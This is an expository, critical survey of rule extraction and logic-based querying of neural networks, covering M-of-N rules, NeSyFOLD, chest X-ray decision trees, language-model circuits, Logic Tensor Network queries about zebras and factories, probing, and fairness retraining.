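E is the share of test examples on which the rule and the neuron disagree. C measures the rule's complexity. To calculate it, we write the rule as ordinary "and" rules, count their conditions, and divide the logarithm of that count by the logarithm of the largest count possible for that number of inputs. The number β sets how heavily complexity counts against a rule.

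The four-input neuron described earlier switches on when at least two of x₁, x₂ and x₃ are on. Its rule expands to three pairs of conditions, or six conditions in total, and the longest counting rule for four inputs has 12. So C is log 6 / log 12, or about 0.72, and E is 0. For the rule "on if x₁ is on", C is 0, but the rule is wrong for a quarter of the input combinations, so E is 0.25. The search returns the two-of-three rule if β is below about 0.35 and the single condition if β is higher. Repeating the search with different values of β shows how much each simplification reduces accuracy.

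Odense and Garcez compared the method with CORELS, a slower program that finds optimal rules. For the first hidden layer of a small network that rates cars, CORELS found rules with 93.4% accuracy, compared with 90.3% for M-of-N rules of similar complexity. On a network that recognises DNA promoters, CORELS ran out of memory, while the M-of-N search took about 12 minutes and found rules with 89% accuracy.

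### Which layers have short rules

The main experiment used three CNNs that recognise handwritten digits. Each had two convolutional layers, a layer of 128 neurons, and an output layer with one neuron per digit. They differed in their activation functions and training.

In the two networks trained in the usual way, only the output layer had rules that were both short and accurate. With no penalty for complexity, the output rules for one network trained on digits were 99.6% accurate and had an average complexity of 0.7. Setting the penalty β to 0.1 cut the complexity to 0.06 and the accuracy only to 98.7%. Networks trained on faces and on pictures of clothing gave similar results. These percentages look less impressive next to a simple baseline, because if an output neuron is on for one digit in ten, the rule "always off" is already about 90% accurate.

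The layer of 128 neurons was the hardest to describe with rules. Odense and Garcez suspect the cause is the combined effect of many weak inputs. Rules for the hidden layers could be much simpler when the first two layers used the tanh activation function, which flattens out at high and low values, than when they used ReLU, which keeps rising.

The third network first learned to reproduce its input images, and its output layer then learned to identify the digits. Its hidden layers were generally easier to describe with rules than those of the other networks, but no rules of any complexity described its output layer accurately. Rules therefore cannot always describe a network's final layer accurately. The abstract nevertheless counts such networks among those with explainable output layers.

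Odense and Garcez also slightly altered 1,000 images so that the digit network misclassified all of them. The most detailed rules for its output layer still classified 376 correctly, so Odense and Garcez suggest that rules might resist such attacks better. But the rules explained the network poorly on these images, disagreeing with it on at least 376 of them, despite their high fidelity on ordinary test images.

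They conclude that rule extraction can explain parts of a deep network, but may be impossible as a general way to explain its internals. This applies most clearly to M-of-N rules, since they did not try richer kinds of rule on the deep networks. Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán (2025), in *Neurosymbolic models based on hybrids of convolutional neural networks and decision trees*, put a decision tree on top of convolutional layers and also found short descriptions near the output, where relatively small groups of neurons determined the classification.

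### NeSyFOLD: from filters to named rules

*NeSyFOLD* (Padalkar, Wang and Gupta, 2024) extracts rules about whole filters in the last convolutional layer, which often respond to recognisable objects. The method has five steps.

1. Train a CNN, then run every training image through it. They used VGG16, a standard design with 512 filters in this layer.
2. Reduce each feature map to a single number, its norm, by squaring all its activations, adding them up and taking the square root.
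3. Set a cut-off for each filter, equal to 0.6 times its average norm plus 0.7 times the standard deviation. The filter is on for an image if its norm is above the cut-off.
4. Give the table of ons and offs, with the class of each image, to a program called FOLD-SE-M. It learns general rules with exceptions, in the style of "birds fly unless they are penguins".
5. Name each filter that appears in the rules. A program takes the ten images with the highest norms, compares the filter's active area with objects that people have outlined, and uses the object that fits best, plus any others that fit nearly as well.

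A finished rule might classify an image as a bathroom if the bathtub filter is on and the bed filter is off, unless an exception applies. The rules replace all the layers after the last convolutional layer. A logic interpreter can trace each classification back to the rule and filters that produced it, but not to the pixels that switched on a filter.

Step 3 discards much of what the network computes. For example, if a filter's norms have a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5, its cut-off is 9.5, so norms of 9.6 and 30 both count as on, while 9.4 counts as off. The original layers would have received the exact activations.

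The names in step 5 are approximate too. Padalkar and colleagues checked by eye whether at least one of the objects in a filter's name was visible where the filter was active. Allowing more objects per name improved the match, because a longer name is more likely to include a visible object. They checked only images that the rules had classified correctly, although a wrong name may matter most when the classification is wrong.

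### Changing the training to shrink the rules

With standard training, the rules contained 120 conditions on average and matched the CNN's answers on 78% of images, compared with 211 conditions and 70% for ERIC. Rule sets became longer and less faithful as the number of classes grew.

Padalkar, Wang and Gupta therefore retrained their networks with Elite BackProp, which encourages each class to rely on a few filters that respond strongly. This cut the average number of conditions to 36, with 80% fidelity.

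Padalkar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Interpretability and Accuracy in Neuro-Symbolic Rule Extraction Using Class-Specific Sparse Filters*, trained the filters to be nearly on or off from the start. Their best version assigned a few filters to each class at random. An extra loss term pushed these filters towards 1 for images of that class and all other filters towards 0, so rounding lost less information.

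The table covers five of the seven datasets, which are photographs of rooms and German traffic signs. Each cell gives the rules' accuracy, their fidelity to the CNN and the number of conditions. The CNN column gives accuracy after standard training, and the retrained networks' accuracy stayed within one percentage point of it.

| Images | CNN's accuracy | Standard training | Elite BackProp | Class-specific filters |
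|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kinds of room | 97% | 92%, 93%, 28 | 92%, 93%, 12 | 98%, 98%, 5 |
| 3 kinds of room | 94% | 84%, 85%, 49 | 86%, 87%, 16 | 95%, 95%, 7 |
| 5 kinds of room | 85% | 64%, 67%, 131 | 67%, 70%, 30 | 75%, 75%, 8 |
| 10 kinds of room | 70% | 42%, 46%, 131 | 44%, 49%, 65 | 61%, 63%, 29 |
| 43 traffic signs | 98% | 75%, 75%, 418 | 85%, 85%, 99 | 95%, 95%, 43 |

Five conditions match the network on 98% of images, so they summarise it very well. But the network was trained to suit them, and they would not necessarily describe one that somebody else had already trained. Even with this training, the best rules for ten kinds of room disagree with the network on more than a third of the images.

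The new training also makes the names harder to trust. It rewards a bedroom filter for being on in every bedroom, whether or not a bed is visible. The naming program may still name the filter "bed", because most bedrooms contain one. In the rule "bedroom if bed", "bed" may then mean little more than "looks like a bedroom".

Extracted rules can be accurate without being faithful to the network. In one variant, Padalkar, Lee and colleagues left out the part of the loss that trains the CNN's output layers and kept only the part that trains the filters. The CNN then did about as well as guessing, but the rules were still 79% accurate, with a fidelity of 24%. FOLD-SE-M learns to predict the class of the image, so it can produce good rules from good filters whatever the final layers do with them. Padalkar and colleagues acknowledge that the result is a stand-alone classifier that does not follow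 the original network at all.

### Chest X-rays and a clinician's changes

Ngan, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Neural-Symbolic Cycle*, used a similar approach to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. They trained a VGG16 network on 400 chest X-rays, half from patients with the condition, and kept another 80 for validation. The network's accuracy was 96.2%. They then used ERIC, which learns from the network's predictions instead of the true classes, to extract a decision tree with 94.5% accuracy and 98.2% fidelity.

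Judging by their decimals, all three figures seem to refer to the 400 training images. If so, the network was wrong on 15 images and the tree on 22, and they disagreed on seven. The tree must then have repeated all 15 of the network's mistakes, but these were images it had been trained on.

The tree used five of the 512 filters. To find out what they responded to, Ngan and colleagues trained a second network to locate nine parts of the chest, and corrected its errors by hand. They named a filter after a region if its active area overlapped closely with that region in at least 70% of the training images. One of the five filters matched the upper middle of the chest, one the outline of the heart, and two the right collarbone, while the fifth matched none of the regions. The heart filter became more active as the area around the heart looked more uniform. This fits a sign doctors look for, since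 fluid hides the heart's edge.

An experienced medical professional reviewed the tree and removed the two collarbone filters and the unidentified one. Two filters for the left and right hilum, where airways and blood vessels enter the lungs, replaced them because changes there could plausibly be linked to effusion. A tree rebuilt from the new selection was 94.8% accurate on the training images.

The clinician judged which filters make medical sense, which could not be determined from the data. Comparing accuracy would not have been enough, because many filters carry similar information. The upper-chest filter alone scored 91.8%. But editing the tree did not change the network, and the 98.2% fidelity is for the tree with the collarbone filters. If those filters influence the network's diagnoses, the more sensible tree does not show it.

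Ngan and colleagues closed this gap by training a "student" network to reproduce the revised tree's answers. It reached 93.8% on the validation images, even in a version with almost 90% fewer parameters. The revised tree therefore specifies what the student should do more than it describes the original network. The study covered one yes-or-no diagnosis and one collection of X-rays, from which the researchers had removed images with artefacts. They had not yet tested the student on different data.

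### Rules from vision transformers

Vision transformers, which have no filters to name, cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and exchange information between all the patches through a mechanism called attention. An additional vector gathers information from all the patches, and the final layer classifies the image from this vector.

In *Symbolic Rule Extraction From Attention-Guided Sparse Representations in Vision Transformers*, Padalkar and Gupta (2025) replace that final layer with one whose neurons are meant to represent visual concepts. Three terms in the loss shape this new layer. The first draws images of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, the second pushes each activation towards 0 or 1, and the third keeps most neurons off. After training, they round the activations and pass them to FOLD-SE-M, as in NeSyFOLD.

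The resulting system was about 5% more accurate than a standard vision transformer. Because the rules make the final decision, they show exactly how the system gets from the concept neurons to a class. They don't explain the earlier steps, including how attention produced the summary. They also don't explain the standard transformer, and the difference in accuracy means the two systems must classify some images differently.

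Some of the rules also depend heavily on the choice of classes. Sawant and Krejčí cite one that classifies an image as a bathroom if it contains no refrigerator, stove or kitchen island. This rule may separate bathrooms from kitchens, but it would also classify an image of a beach as a bathroom.

### Features and circuits in language models

Superposition also affects language models, which are transformers too. Researchers usually separate the overlapping concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network. It converts a layer's activations into a longer list of numbers, nearly all zero, and can rebuild the activations from that list. For the two-neuron layer above, a good autoencoder would produce three numbers, one each for smoke, siren and doors. Researchers call these numbers features and name each one by looking at the texts in which it is high.

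Sawant and Krejčí describe work from 2024 that found tens of millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic. When researchers artificially increased the activation of the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model wrote as if it were the bridge. This is good evidence that the feature affects the output, but it does not show when the model would normally use the feature or what it would combine it with.

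The quality of such features is still in dispute, partly because nobody has a list of the concepts that a model uses. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) avoids this problem by using sentences with known parts, such as "actor" as the subject. It measures how likely a feature is to have a higher value for a sentence that contains a given part than for one that doesn't. As expected, autoencoders trained in the usual way scored lower than ones trained to match the known parts, but the usual way is often the only option in practice.

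To get from features to rules, researchers must also find out how one feature leads to another. They look for circuits, which are groups of components responsible for a particular behaviour. One well-studied example is the induction head. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, one part of the circuit finds the earlier "Aunt" and another copies the word that followed it. This behaviour can be written as the rule "if the current word has occurred before, predict the word that came after it". Researchers have also analysed the circuit that GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, uses to identify which of two people receives something when the other person is named twice. Some components detect the repeated name, some suppress it, and others copy the remaining name to the output.

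Researchers test a circuit by replacing some of its activations, as in causal abstraction. This is stricter than measuring fidelity, because it checks the parts of an explanation as well as its final answer. It is also slow, and the faster alternatives only estimate the effects. It can also mislead if the map is too flexible, since Sutter and colleagues obtained perfect scores from untrained models on the task with the two people.

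SHIFT, another method that Sawant and Krejčí describe, lets people edit circuits built from sparse features. A model that infers someone's profession from a text may rely on the person's gender. A reviewer inspects the circuit's features and switches off gender-related ones, such as those that respond to feminine pronouns. This reduces the model's reliance on gender in this one task.

None of these results is a rule set for a whole language model. According to Sawant and Krejčí, most detailed circuits come from small models, narrow tasks or artificial tests. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) applies the older idea of rule extraction to individual features in attention layers. *Symbols and Neurons* (Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, 2026) reviews 273 studies of symbolic explanation in deep learning, 79 of them about extraction. It still lists measuring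 causal faithfulness at scale as an open problem.

Even a circuit that predicts the model's output may misdescribe how the model computes it. Many circuits rely on transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders but reproduce a layer's output from its input. A transcoder might partly memorise the layer's outputs instead of computing them as the layer does, much as the four-row table matched the alarm network. The explanation would then hold for familiar texts but could fail on new ones. One proposed remedy is to train the transcoder to match both the layer's output and how that output changes when the input changes slightly.

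## Asking a trained network questions in first-order logic

A user can propose one rule and measure how well a deep network satisfies it, instead of searching the network for all its rules. The resulting satisfaction level ranges from 0 (the rule fails completely) to 1 (it holds completely). The user also chooses the rule's vocabulary. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez argue in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to AI Alignment* that rules about pixels would be precise but too complicated to use, so they query networks about objects, shapes and colours.

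### Degrees of truth

Their queries use Logic Tensor Networks, which Badreddine, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2022) describe in full in *Logic Tensor Networks*. The framework grounds every symbol in numbers. An object, such as a room, is a list of numbers, perhaps sensor readings or pixels. A predicate, such as Smoke, is a function, often a neural network, that turns those numbers into a truth value from 0 to 1. If A has the value a and B has the value b, the connectives work as follows.

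| Formula | Truth value |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B | ab |
| A or B | a + b − ab |
| if A, then B | 1 − a + ab |

If smoke has a truth value of 0.9 and the siren has 0.6, "if smoke, then siren" again comes to 0.64. When every value is 0 or 1, the formulas give the same results as classical logic.

A variable stands for a finite list of examples, not for every object that could exist. "For all x" therefore has to summarise n truth values in one number. It does so through their shortfalls from 1:

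1 − [((1 − a₁)ᵖ + … + (1 − aₙ)ᵖ) / n]^(1/p)

The user chooses p. Suppose "if smoke, then siren" has the values 1, 1, 0.9 and 0.4 in four rooms. The formula gives 0.825 with p = 1, which is the plain average, 0.70 with p = 2, and about 0.55 with p = 5. As p grows, the result approaches the lowest value, 0.4. A similar formula for "there is an x" gives a result closer to the highest value.

The same formulas can be used for training and querying, but a query only evaluates the formula and leaves the weights fixed. Badreddine and colleagues trained networks on incomplete facts about which of 14 people smoked, had cancer or were friends, along with rules such as "smokers have cancer". During training, they also queried two rules that were not in the training set. The satisfaction level rose towards 1 for "everyone with cancer smokes" and fell towards 0 for "if either of two people has cancer,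 they are friends". They used p = 2 for most of the training rules but p = 5 for the queries, so that a single exception would count for more when checking a rule than when learning one.

The answer to a query applies to just one of the many trained networks that could satisfy the same training rules. Badreddine and colleagues show this with a system that is given only the rule "A or B" and starts with the values of A and B both at 0. Both values rose to 1 in all ten training runs. The query "A" then scores 1, although "A or B" does not entail A. The researchers found the counterexample, with A false and B true, only when they changed the training objective to search for one.

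### From activations to predicates

In *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Interactive Learning and Conceptual Grounding*, Wagner and d'Avila Garcez (2021) queried GoogLeNet, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The network's output score for "zebra" can serve directly as the predicate Zebra(x). It has no output for "striped", so they built that predicate with a concept probe, in four steps.

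1. Collect 150 images that show stripes and 150 that do not.
2. Run them through the network and record the activations at one layer, usually the last one before the final classifier.
3. Train a single extra neuron to tell the two groups apart from these activations. GoogLeNet's own weights do not change.
4. For any new image, use this neuron's output, a number between 0 and 1, as the truth value of Stripe(x).

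Wagner and d'Avila Garcez made probes for stripes, dots, zigzags and "equid", meaning a member of the horse family. A user can add a concept at any time without changing the network, though both researchers concede that collecting the example images may be impractical.

A probe can also succeed when the network has not learned the concept. The layer before GoogLeNet's classifier has 1,024 outputs, and a linear probe with that many inputs can fit almost any labelling of the 300 training images, so it has to be judged by its accuracy on new images. Wagner keeps a concept only if its probe reaches 85% accuracy, taking lower accuracy to mean that the network has not learned a distinct representation of it. Even good accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline, since *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar et al., 2020) points out that probes can sometimes beat chance on labels that are meaningless noise.

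### Zebras and a quagga

The main query was whether the network classes every striped horse-like animal as a zebra:

∀x (Equid(x) ∧ Stripe(x) → Zebra(x))

The satisfaction level was 0.98 over 3,000 ImageNet images. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez take this as a global explanation: the network assigns any horse-like object with stripes to the zebra class.

For a local explanation, the user drops "for all" and looks at the truth values for one image. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use the example of the quagga, an extinct animal with a brown striped coat, which was new to the network. The equid and stripe probes both responded to the picture, and GoogLeNet classed it as a zebra. This answer is defensible because zoologists regard the quagga as a subspecies of the plains zebra, but they later retrained the network to exclude it.

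The explanation is that the network called the quagga a zebra because it is horse-like and striped. The three truth values show only that the network's activations contained signs of a horse-like shape and of stripes, and that its output was "zebra". They do not show that these signs led to the output. The global query has the same gap and a separate problem.

### What a score of 0.98 means

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so a photograph of a teapot satisfies the zebra rule. Suppose that only 100 of the 3,000 images show striped horse-like animals, and that the network calls none of them a zebra. The rule then fails on every image it applies to. But it counts as fully true for the other 2,900 images, so a plain average gives 0.967. With p = 2 the score is about 0.82, and with p = 5 it is 0.49.

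This is a version of the raven paradox, a puzzle about what counts as evidence that all ravens are black. *Analyzing Differentiable Fuzzy Implications* (van Krieken, Acar and van Harmelen, 2020) compares two observers. One has seen a thousand black ravens and one raven that is not black. The other has seen one raven that is not black and a thousand things that are neither black nor ravens. "Ravens are black" has the same truth value for both, although the second observer has never seen a black raven.

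The table shows that the score depends little on the relevant images. Each row assumes 3,000 images and truth values of exactly 0 or 1.

| Images that meet the condition | Of these, images that break the rule | Plain average | p = 2 | p = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 300 | 1 | 0.9997 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.967 | 0.82 | 0.49 |

Wagner's thesis, which reports the same zebra query, gives p = 2, so a score of 0.98 over 3,000 images corresponds to roughly one outright violation. That score would strongly support the rule if the sample contained 300 striped horse-like animals, but would not support it if there was only one. Neither the thesis nor the 2021 paper reports how many there were. A sample drawn evenly from ImageNet's 1,000 classes would have contained about three zebras.

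Intermediate truth values make the score even harder to interpret. If a stripe probe gives clearly striped animals only 0.5, the condition is at most half true, and an image that breaks the rule loses at most half a point. A probe that gives intermediate values therefore makes a rule look better. Even trivial rules can score below 1. *Optimisation in Neurosymbolic Learning Systems* (2024) lists the "identity principle", that "if A, then A" should always have the value 1. The formula used here violates this principle, since it gives "if A, then A" a value of 1 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 when A has the value 0.5.

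### Restricting the question

The most direct remedy is to leave out the images to which the rule does not apply. Badreddine and colleagues provide "guarded" quantifiers, which select the examples that meet a condition and average over only those. In their example, three objects have the values 0.2, 0.7 and 0.8 for some property, and only the last two meet the condition. The rule scores (1 + 0.7 + 0.8) / 3 = 0.83 when written as an implication and (0.7 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.75 with the guard. For the 100 misclassified animals above, the guarded score is 0 for any value of p.

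A guard needs a yes-or-no condition, but probes give degrees, so the user has to pick a cut-off. A cut-off of 0.5 for "striped" may select quite different images from a cut-off of 0.9. If no image passes, Logic Tensor Networks give a "for all" statement a score of 1 by convention. A guarded score therefore needs to be reported with the number of images that passed.

The result also depends on which half of the rule becomes the guard. "If it is a striped horse-like animal, the network labels it a zebra" is logically equivalent to "If the network does not label it a zebra, it is not a striped horse-like animal", and the implication formula gives both the same value for every image. But their guarded versions can give very different results. If the network labels none of the 3,000 images a zebra, a guard on "not labelled a zebra" includes all of them, and the result is again the plain average,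 0.967.

Raising p makes violations more visible, but it is a cruder remedy. As the table shows, a single bad image among 3,000 then lowers the score to 0.80, and the stripe probe may just have got that image wrong.

It is often better to compute a truth value for each image than a single number for all of them. The user can do this by leaving "for all" out of the query, then sort the images by truth value and look at those with the lowest values. These exceptions may all be foals, or all be photographs taken from behind.

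A perfect guarded score does not show that stripes make any difference, because a network that called every horse a zebra would also call every striped horse a zebra. The user can check this by asking about horse-like animals without stripes. If the network classes those as zebras too, the rule does not need the condition "striped".

### Factories in CLIP

Doran and colleagues had illustrated a "truly explainable" system with one that explains why a picture shows a factory by pointing to the things in it. Wagner also tried the method on this example, using CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on 400 million images paired with text from the web. CLIP turns an image into one list of numbers and a caption into another, and training makes the two lists similar when the caption matches the image.

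Wagner collected 100 images each of machines, concrete, boxes and factories, and trained a probe for each category on CLIP's image numbers. The table gives the satisfaction levels, and its last column converts them into outright violations using 2,000 × (1 − score)². This formula assumes that all four queries used the same 2,000 images and p = 2.

| Query | Score | Equivalent number of violations |
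|---|---|---|
| If there are machines, concrete and boxes, it is a factory | 0.97 | 2 |
| If it is a factory, there are machines | 0.92 | 13 |
| If it is a factory, there is concrete | 0.86 | 39 |
| If it is a factory, there are boxes | 0.46 | 583 |

The low score is the most informative one. An image can violate "if it is a factory, there are boxes" only to the extent that it counts as a factory, so more than 570 of the images must have counted as factories at least in part. The query about machines therefore does not hold merely because few images met its condition. It had only thirteen exceptions among hundreds of factories. For the first query, there is no similar evidence of how many images contained machines, concrete and boxes together.

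Wagner concludes that boxes seem to be the least important of the three concepts to the model, and that the method meets Doran and colleagues' standard. But "factory" was also a probe, trained on the same numbers as the other three, and none of the four receives another's output. The scores measure how often four separate classifiers agree, and they may agree only because pictures of factories usually show machines. The scores can't show reasoning from machines to factory, because the system has no such step.

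A second version needs no example images. The user types "A photo of a concrete floor", and ConceptNet, a database of everyday word meanings, supplies alternatives such as wooden, tiled and linoleum floors. CLIP compares the image with each caption, and a softmax turns the similarities into truth values that add up to 1. The first rule in the table again scored 0.97. But on Doran and colleagues' picture, linoleum got a truth value of 0.68 and concrete 0.32.

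These two values account for the whole total, so the other floors received values near 0. If ConceptNet had not supplied linoleum, concrete would have scored close to 1 for the same picture and network. The truth value of "concrete floor" therefore depends on which alternatives are on the list, and a low value does not necessarily mean that CLIP detected no sign of concrete.

### Information that a network has but may not use

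GoogLeNet has to recognise tigers as well as zebras, so its activations may well carry information about stripes. It might still identify zebras mainly by their manes and head shape. The stripe probe would work just as well in that case, and so would the query, since nearly every zebra has stripes. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, says that early research with probes largely assumed that a network uses the information a probe finds.

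TCAV, the 2018 method by Been Kim and colleagues on which the zebra study builds, partly tests this. It calculates whether moving the activations slightly in the direction that the probe associates with stripes would raise the network's zebra score. Wagner compared TCAV's scores with the truth values of "if zebra, then stripes" at nine layers of GoogLeNet, using 30 pictures of zebras. TCAV's scores varied a lot from layer to layer, while the truth values were stable, and Wagner considers this stability an advantage.

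The truth value's greater stability across layers may not be an advantage over TCAV's score. All 30 pictures show zebras, so the truth value mainly reflects whether the probe can detect stripes at that layer. TCAV's score measures the effect of stripes on the output, which may really differ between layers. Replacing it with the truth value loses the link to the network's decision.

A stronger test is to remove the information and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues did this with language models, in a procedure they call amnesic probing. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations, and the weights define a direction. The procedure subtracts the part of the activations that lies in that direction. If a layer has two neurons with activations (3, 1) and the probe weights both equally, the part to subtract is (2, 2), which leaves (1, −1). After the subtraction, the probe's sum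 is 0 for every input, so the probe can no longer distinguish inputs. A newly trained probe may still recover the information from another direction, so the procedure repeats until linear probes fail.

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) sets out the full test as four questions. Applied to the zebra network, they would be:

1. Do the activations contain information about stripes?
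2. Does the network get worse at recognising zebras when the stripe information is gone?
3. Does it get worse by more than it would after losing the same amount of random information?
4. Does putting the stripe information back restore most of its performance?

A probe answers only the first question, and the zebra study includes no removal test that would answer the others.

Belinkov describes a 2018 study that used a probe to adjust a language model's activations and concluded that probes can identify features the model uses. Elazar and colleagues, who also studied language models, removed properties such as parts of speech and concluded that probes do not always identify such features.

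Removal tests can mislead too. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) tested models that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Removing the labels that determine the right answer did not reduce performance, so unchanged performance is poor evidence that a model does not use a feature. Performance holds up when there are few labels, because removal then changes only a few of the many directions. The paper proposes keeping only the directions that the probes found and deleting the rest. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a drop in performance is also hard to interpret when removal is imperfect, since the procedure may have damaged other information.

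The objection to probes still holds for the zebra query as published, but it does not rule out the approach. A removal test on stripes, with a random control, would require a series of further stripe probes but no retraining of GoogLeNet. A drop clearly larger than the control's would be good evidence that the network uses stripes, but the absence of a drop would not settle the question.

### Rules that nobody thinks to check

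Wagner also recreated a well-known case in which a classifier tells wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. The training set had 80 images, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Wagner then trained a snow probe on 25 landscapes and queried the classifier on 1,000 ImageNet images. The statement "If the classifier sees a wolf, there is snow" had a high satisfaction level, and the classifier labelled a husky photographed in snow as a wolf.

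The query confirmed the flaw, but Wagner had introduced it and so knew which question to ask. A user who did not suspect the background would have asked about ears and fur. Wagner acknowledges this limit and suggests starting with a method such as LIME, which highlights the parts of a single picture that most affect the network's answer. If LIME highlights snow, the user can make a snow probe and check whether the pattern holds across the whole dataset. Someone must still recognise what the highlighted pixels have in common.

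A computer could also generate the questions. With 20 concepts, each of which may be present or absent, there are 9,920 possible conditions that combine up to three concepts, few enough to check them all. But rules whose conditions almost no image meets would often score best, so the search would have to consider how many images each rule covers. Badreddine and colleagues assume that the user already has a statement to test, and leave finding such statements to future work.

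A search can only use concepts that have probes. CLIP learned from captions, and Wagner notes that it therefore tends to ignore objects that captions leave out, which could be dangerous in a self-driving car. A probe for such an object may be less than 85% accurate, and the method would then drop the concept, so no query could mention it. A linear probe may also miss a concept that the network represents in a more complicated way, and the user then could not ask about something that affects the network's decisions.

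## Correcting a network by training it on new rules

A query evaluates a rule without changing the network's weights, so the classifier that took a husky in snow for a wolf will make the same mistake again. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez complain that most explanation methods only reveal a fault, leaving the user to collect more data and retrain without knowing whether that will fix it. They propose adding a rule against the fault to the training objective.

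### From a failed query to a new rule

Wagner and Garcez (2021), in *Neural-Symbolic Integration for Fairness in AI*, describe the procedure as a loop.

1. Train the network on the data and on any rules that are already available.
2. Query the network on rules that it ought to satisfy.
3. Put every rule that scores below a chosen threshold on a list.
4. Use another explanation method to look for faults that nobody thought to query, and add rules against those to the list.
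5. Add the list to the knowledge base and continue training from the saved weights.
6. Query again, and repeat until the user is content.

Step 3 makes sense only if each query describes how the network should behave. The query "If it is a factory, there are boxes" scored 0.46 for CLIP, which is useful to know, but using it as a requirement in the loop would train the network to detect boxes in factories that have none.

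The objective in steps 1 and 5 is

θ* = argmax Sat(K)

where θ stands for all the weights, K is the knowledge base, and Sat(K) is its satisfaction level. Labelled examples count as sentences in K too, such as "this applicant defaulted". Training therefore searches for weights that make the labels and the rules as true as possible together.

### How a violated rule changes the weights

Suppose the new rule is "if an animal is horse-like and striped but not black and white, it is not a zebra". Let c be the truth value of the whole condition for one image, and z the network's zebra score. The formulas used in Logic Tensor Networks give the rule a value of 1 − c + c(1 − z), which simplifies to 1 − cz.

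For an image with c = 0.9 and z = 0.8, the value is 0.28. Lowering z by 0.1 raises it to 0.37. Training calculates how the value changes with each score, traces this back through the network to each weight, and moves the weights in the direction that raises the value. A teapot has c near 0, so its zebra score hardly affects the value. But all images share the same weights, so a change made for one image can alter the results for others.

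Lowering c can also repair the violation. A reduction of 0.1 raises the value to 0.36, almost as much as lowering z does. Training could therefore teach the network to satisfy the rule by scoring the animal as less striped, or as more black and white, while still labelling it a zebra. *Declarative Encoding of Fairness in Logic Tensor Networks* (Greco, Alberici and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by using a different formula, the Gödel implication, which gives the value 1 if the condition is no truer than the conclusion, and otherwise the value of the conclusion. In the example, "not a zebra" has the value 0.2, so the rule does too. A slight change in c doesn't affect that value, so only a lower zebra score helps.

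The number p in the formula for "for all" determines how much weight training gives each image. Suppose one image falls short of the rule by 0.72 and another by 0.1. With p = 1, both get the same weight. With p = 2, the first gets 7.2 times as much as the second, and with p = 5 about 2,700 times as much. A high p makes training concentrate on the images that violate the rule most, which is a drawback if they are mislabelled.

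### The quagga correction

Wagner and d'Avila Garcez tried the loop on GoogLeNet, which had classed a picture of a quagga as a zebra. They trained two further concept probes, for black-and-white and for colourful objects, and joined them with a softmax. Then they added the rule

∀x (Equid(x) ∧ Stripe(x) ∧ ¬BlackAndWhite(x) → ¬Zebra(x))

The rule's satisfaction level rose from 0.09 before retraining to 0.94 after five iterations. The quagga's zebra score was then 0.08, while "horse-like and striped" still had a value of 0.97 for the same picture. So for this picture, training had not satisfied the rule by making the network unable to detect the stripes.

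The papers do not specify which weights the training changed, so it is unclear how informative the stable value of 0.97 is. The probes normally take their input from the layer just before the classifier. If training changed only the classifier, the probes' inputs stayed the same and their values could hardly have changed. The stable value is informative only if training also changed earlier layers.

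The papers also do not state which images the rule was scored on, but judging by the score of 0.09, they must have been a special selection, possibly only the quagga. Wagner used p = 2 in these experiments, so a score of 0.09 means that the average squared shortfall was 0.83. No shortfall can exceed 1, so at least 83% of the images must have violated the rule. In a general sample, such as the 3,000 ImageNet pictures used for the zebra query, almost no image would meet the rule's condition, and the score would have been close to 1 from the start.

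Wagner and d'Avila Garcez conclude that the network now classifies only black-and-white objects as zebras, but the figures do not establish that it still recognises zebras. A network that never classifies anything as a zebra satisfies the rule perfectly, and training can approach this result by lowering the bias of the zebra neuron. If the quagga had scored 0.91 before, a bias shift large enough to lower its score to 0.08 would also lower an ordinary zebra's score from 0.99 to 0.46.

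The missing test would compare the network's accuracy on ordinary zebras, horses and the other classes before and after retraining, and would include many new pictures of brown striped animals. Pictures of zebras at sunset would also be useful, since the colour probe might respond to the light rather than the coat. The same figures appear in a 2021 paper by Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in Wagner's thesis and in the later paper on AI alignment, so the three publications report one experiment and one test image.

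### Fairness rules for income, credit and recidivism

Wagner and Garcez tested the loop more extensively on fairness. They used two common measures based on how often a model gives each group the positive outcome. If a lender approves 45% of women and 60% of men, the demographic parity difference is 0.15 and the disparate impact ratio is 45/60 = 0.75. Equal approval rates would give a difference of 0 and a ratio of 1. A widely used rule of thumb requires a ratio of at least 0.8.

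The first experiment used simulated loan applicants, 5,000 of each gender. The simulation gave each applicant a true quality as a customer, which did not depend on gender, and then introduced reporting errors into the women's records. A network trained on the resulting data treated men and women differently. To see where the difference came from, Wagner and Garcez used SHAP, which estimates how much each input feature contributes to a prediction.

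They then divided the women into five equal groups by true quality, did the same with the men, and added five rules of this form:

∀x ∈ Fᵢ, y ∈ Mᵢ: Default(x) ↔ Default(y)

Here Fᵢ and Mᵢ are the women and men in quality group i. Retraining reduced the disparity from 0.64 to less than 0.001. Wagner and Garcez call this figure disparate impact, but it must be a difference, because the ratio would have moved towards 1. They acknowledge that such an ideal measure of similarity may not be available in practice.

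With a plain average, the rule is stricter than Wagner's interpretation, which is that the two groups must default equally often. If exactly half the women and half the men in a group default, the rates are equal, but half of all woman–man pairs still violate the rule. The rule is fully satisfied only if everyone in both groups gets the same prediction.

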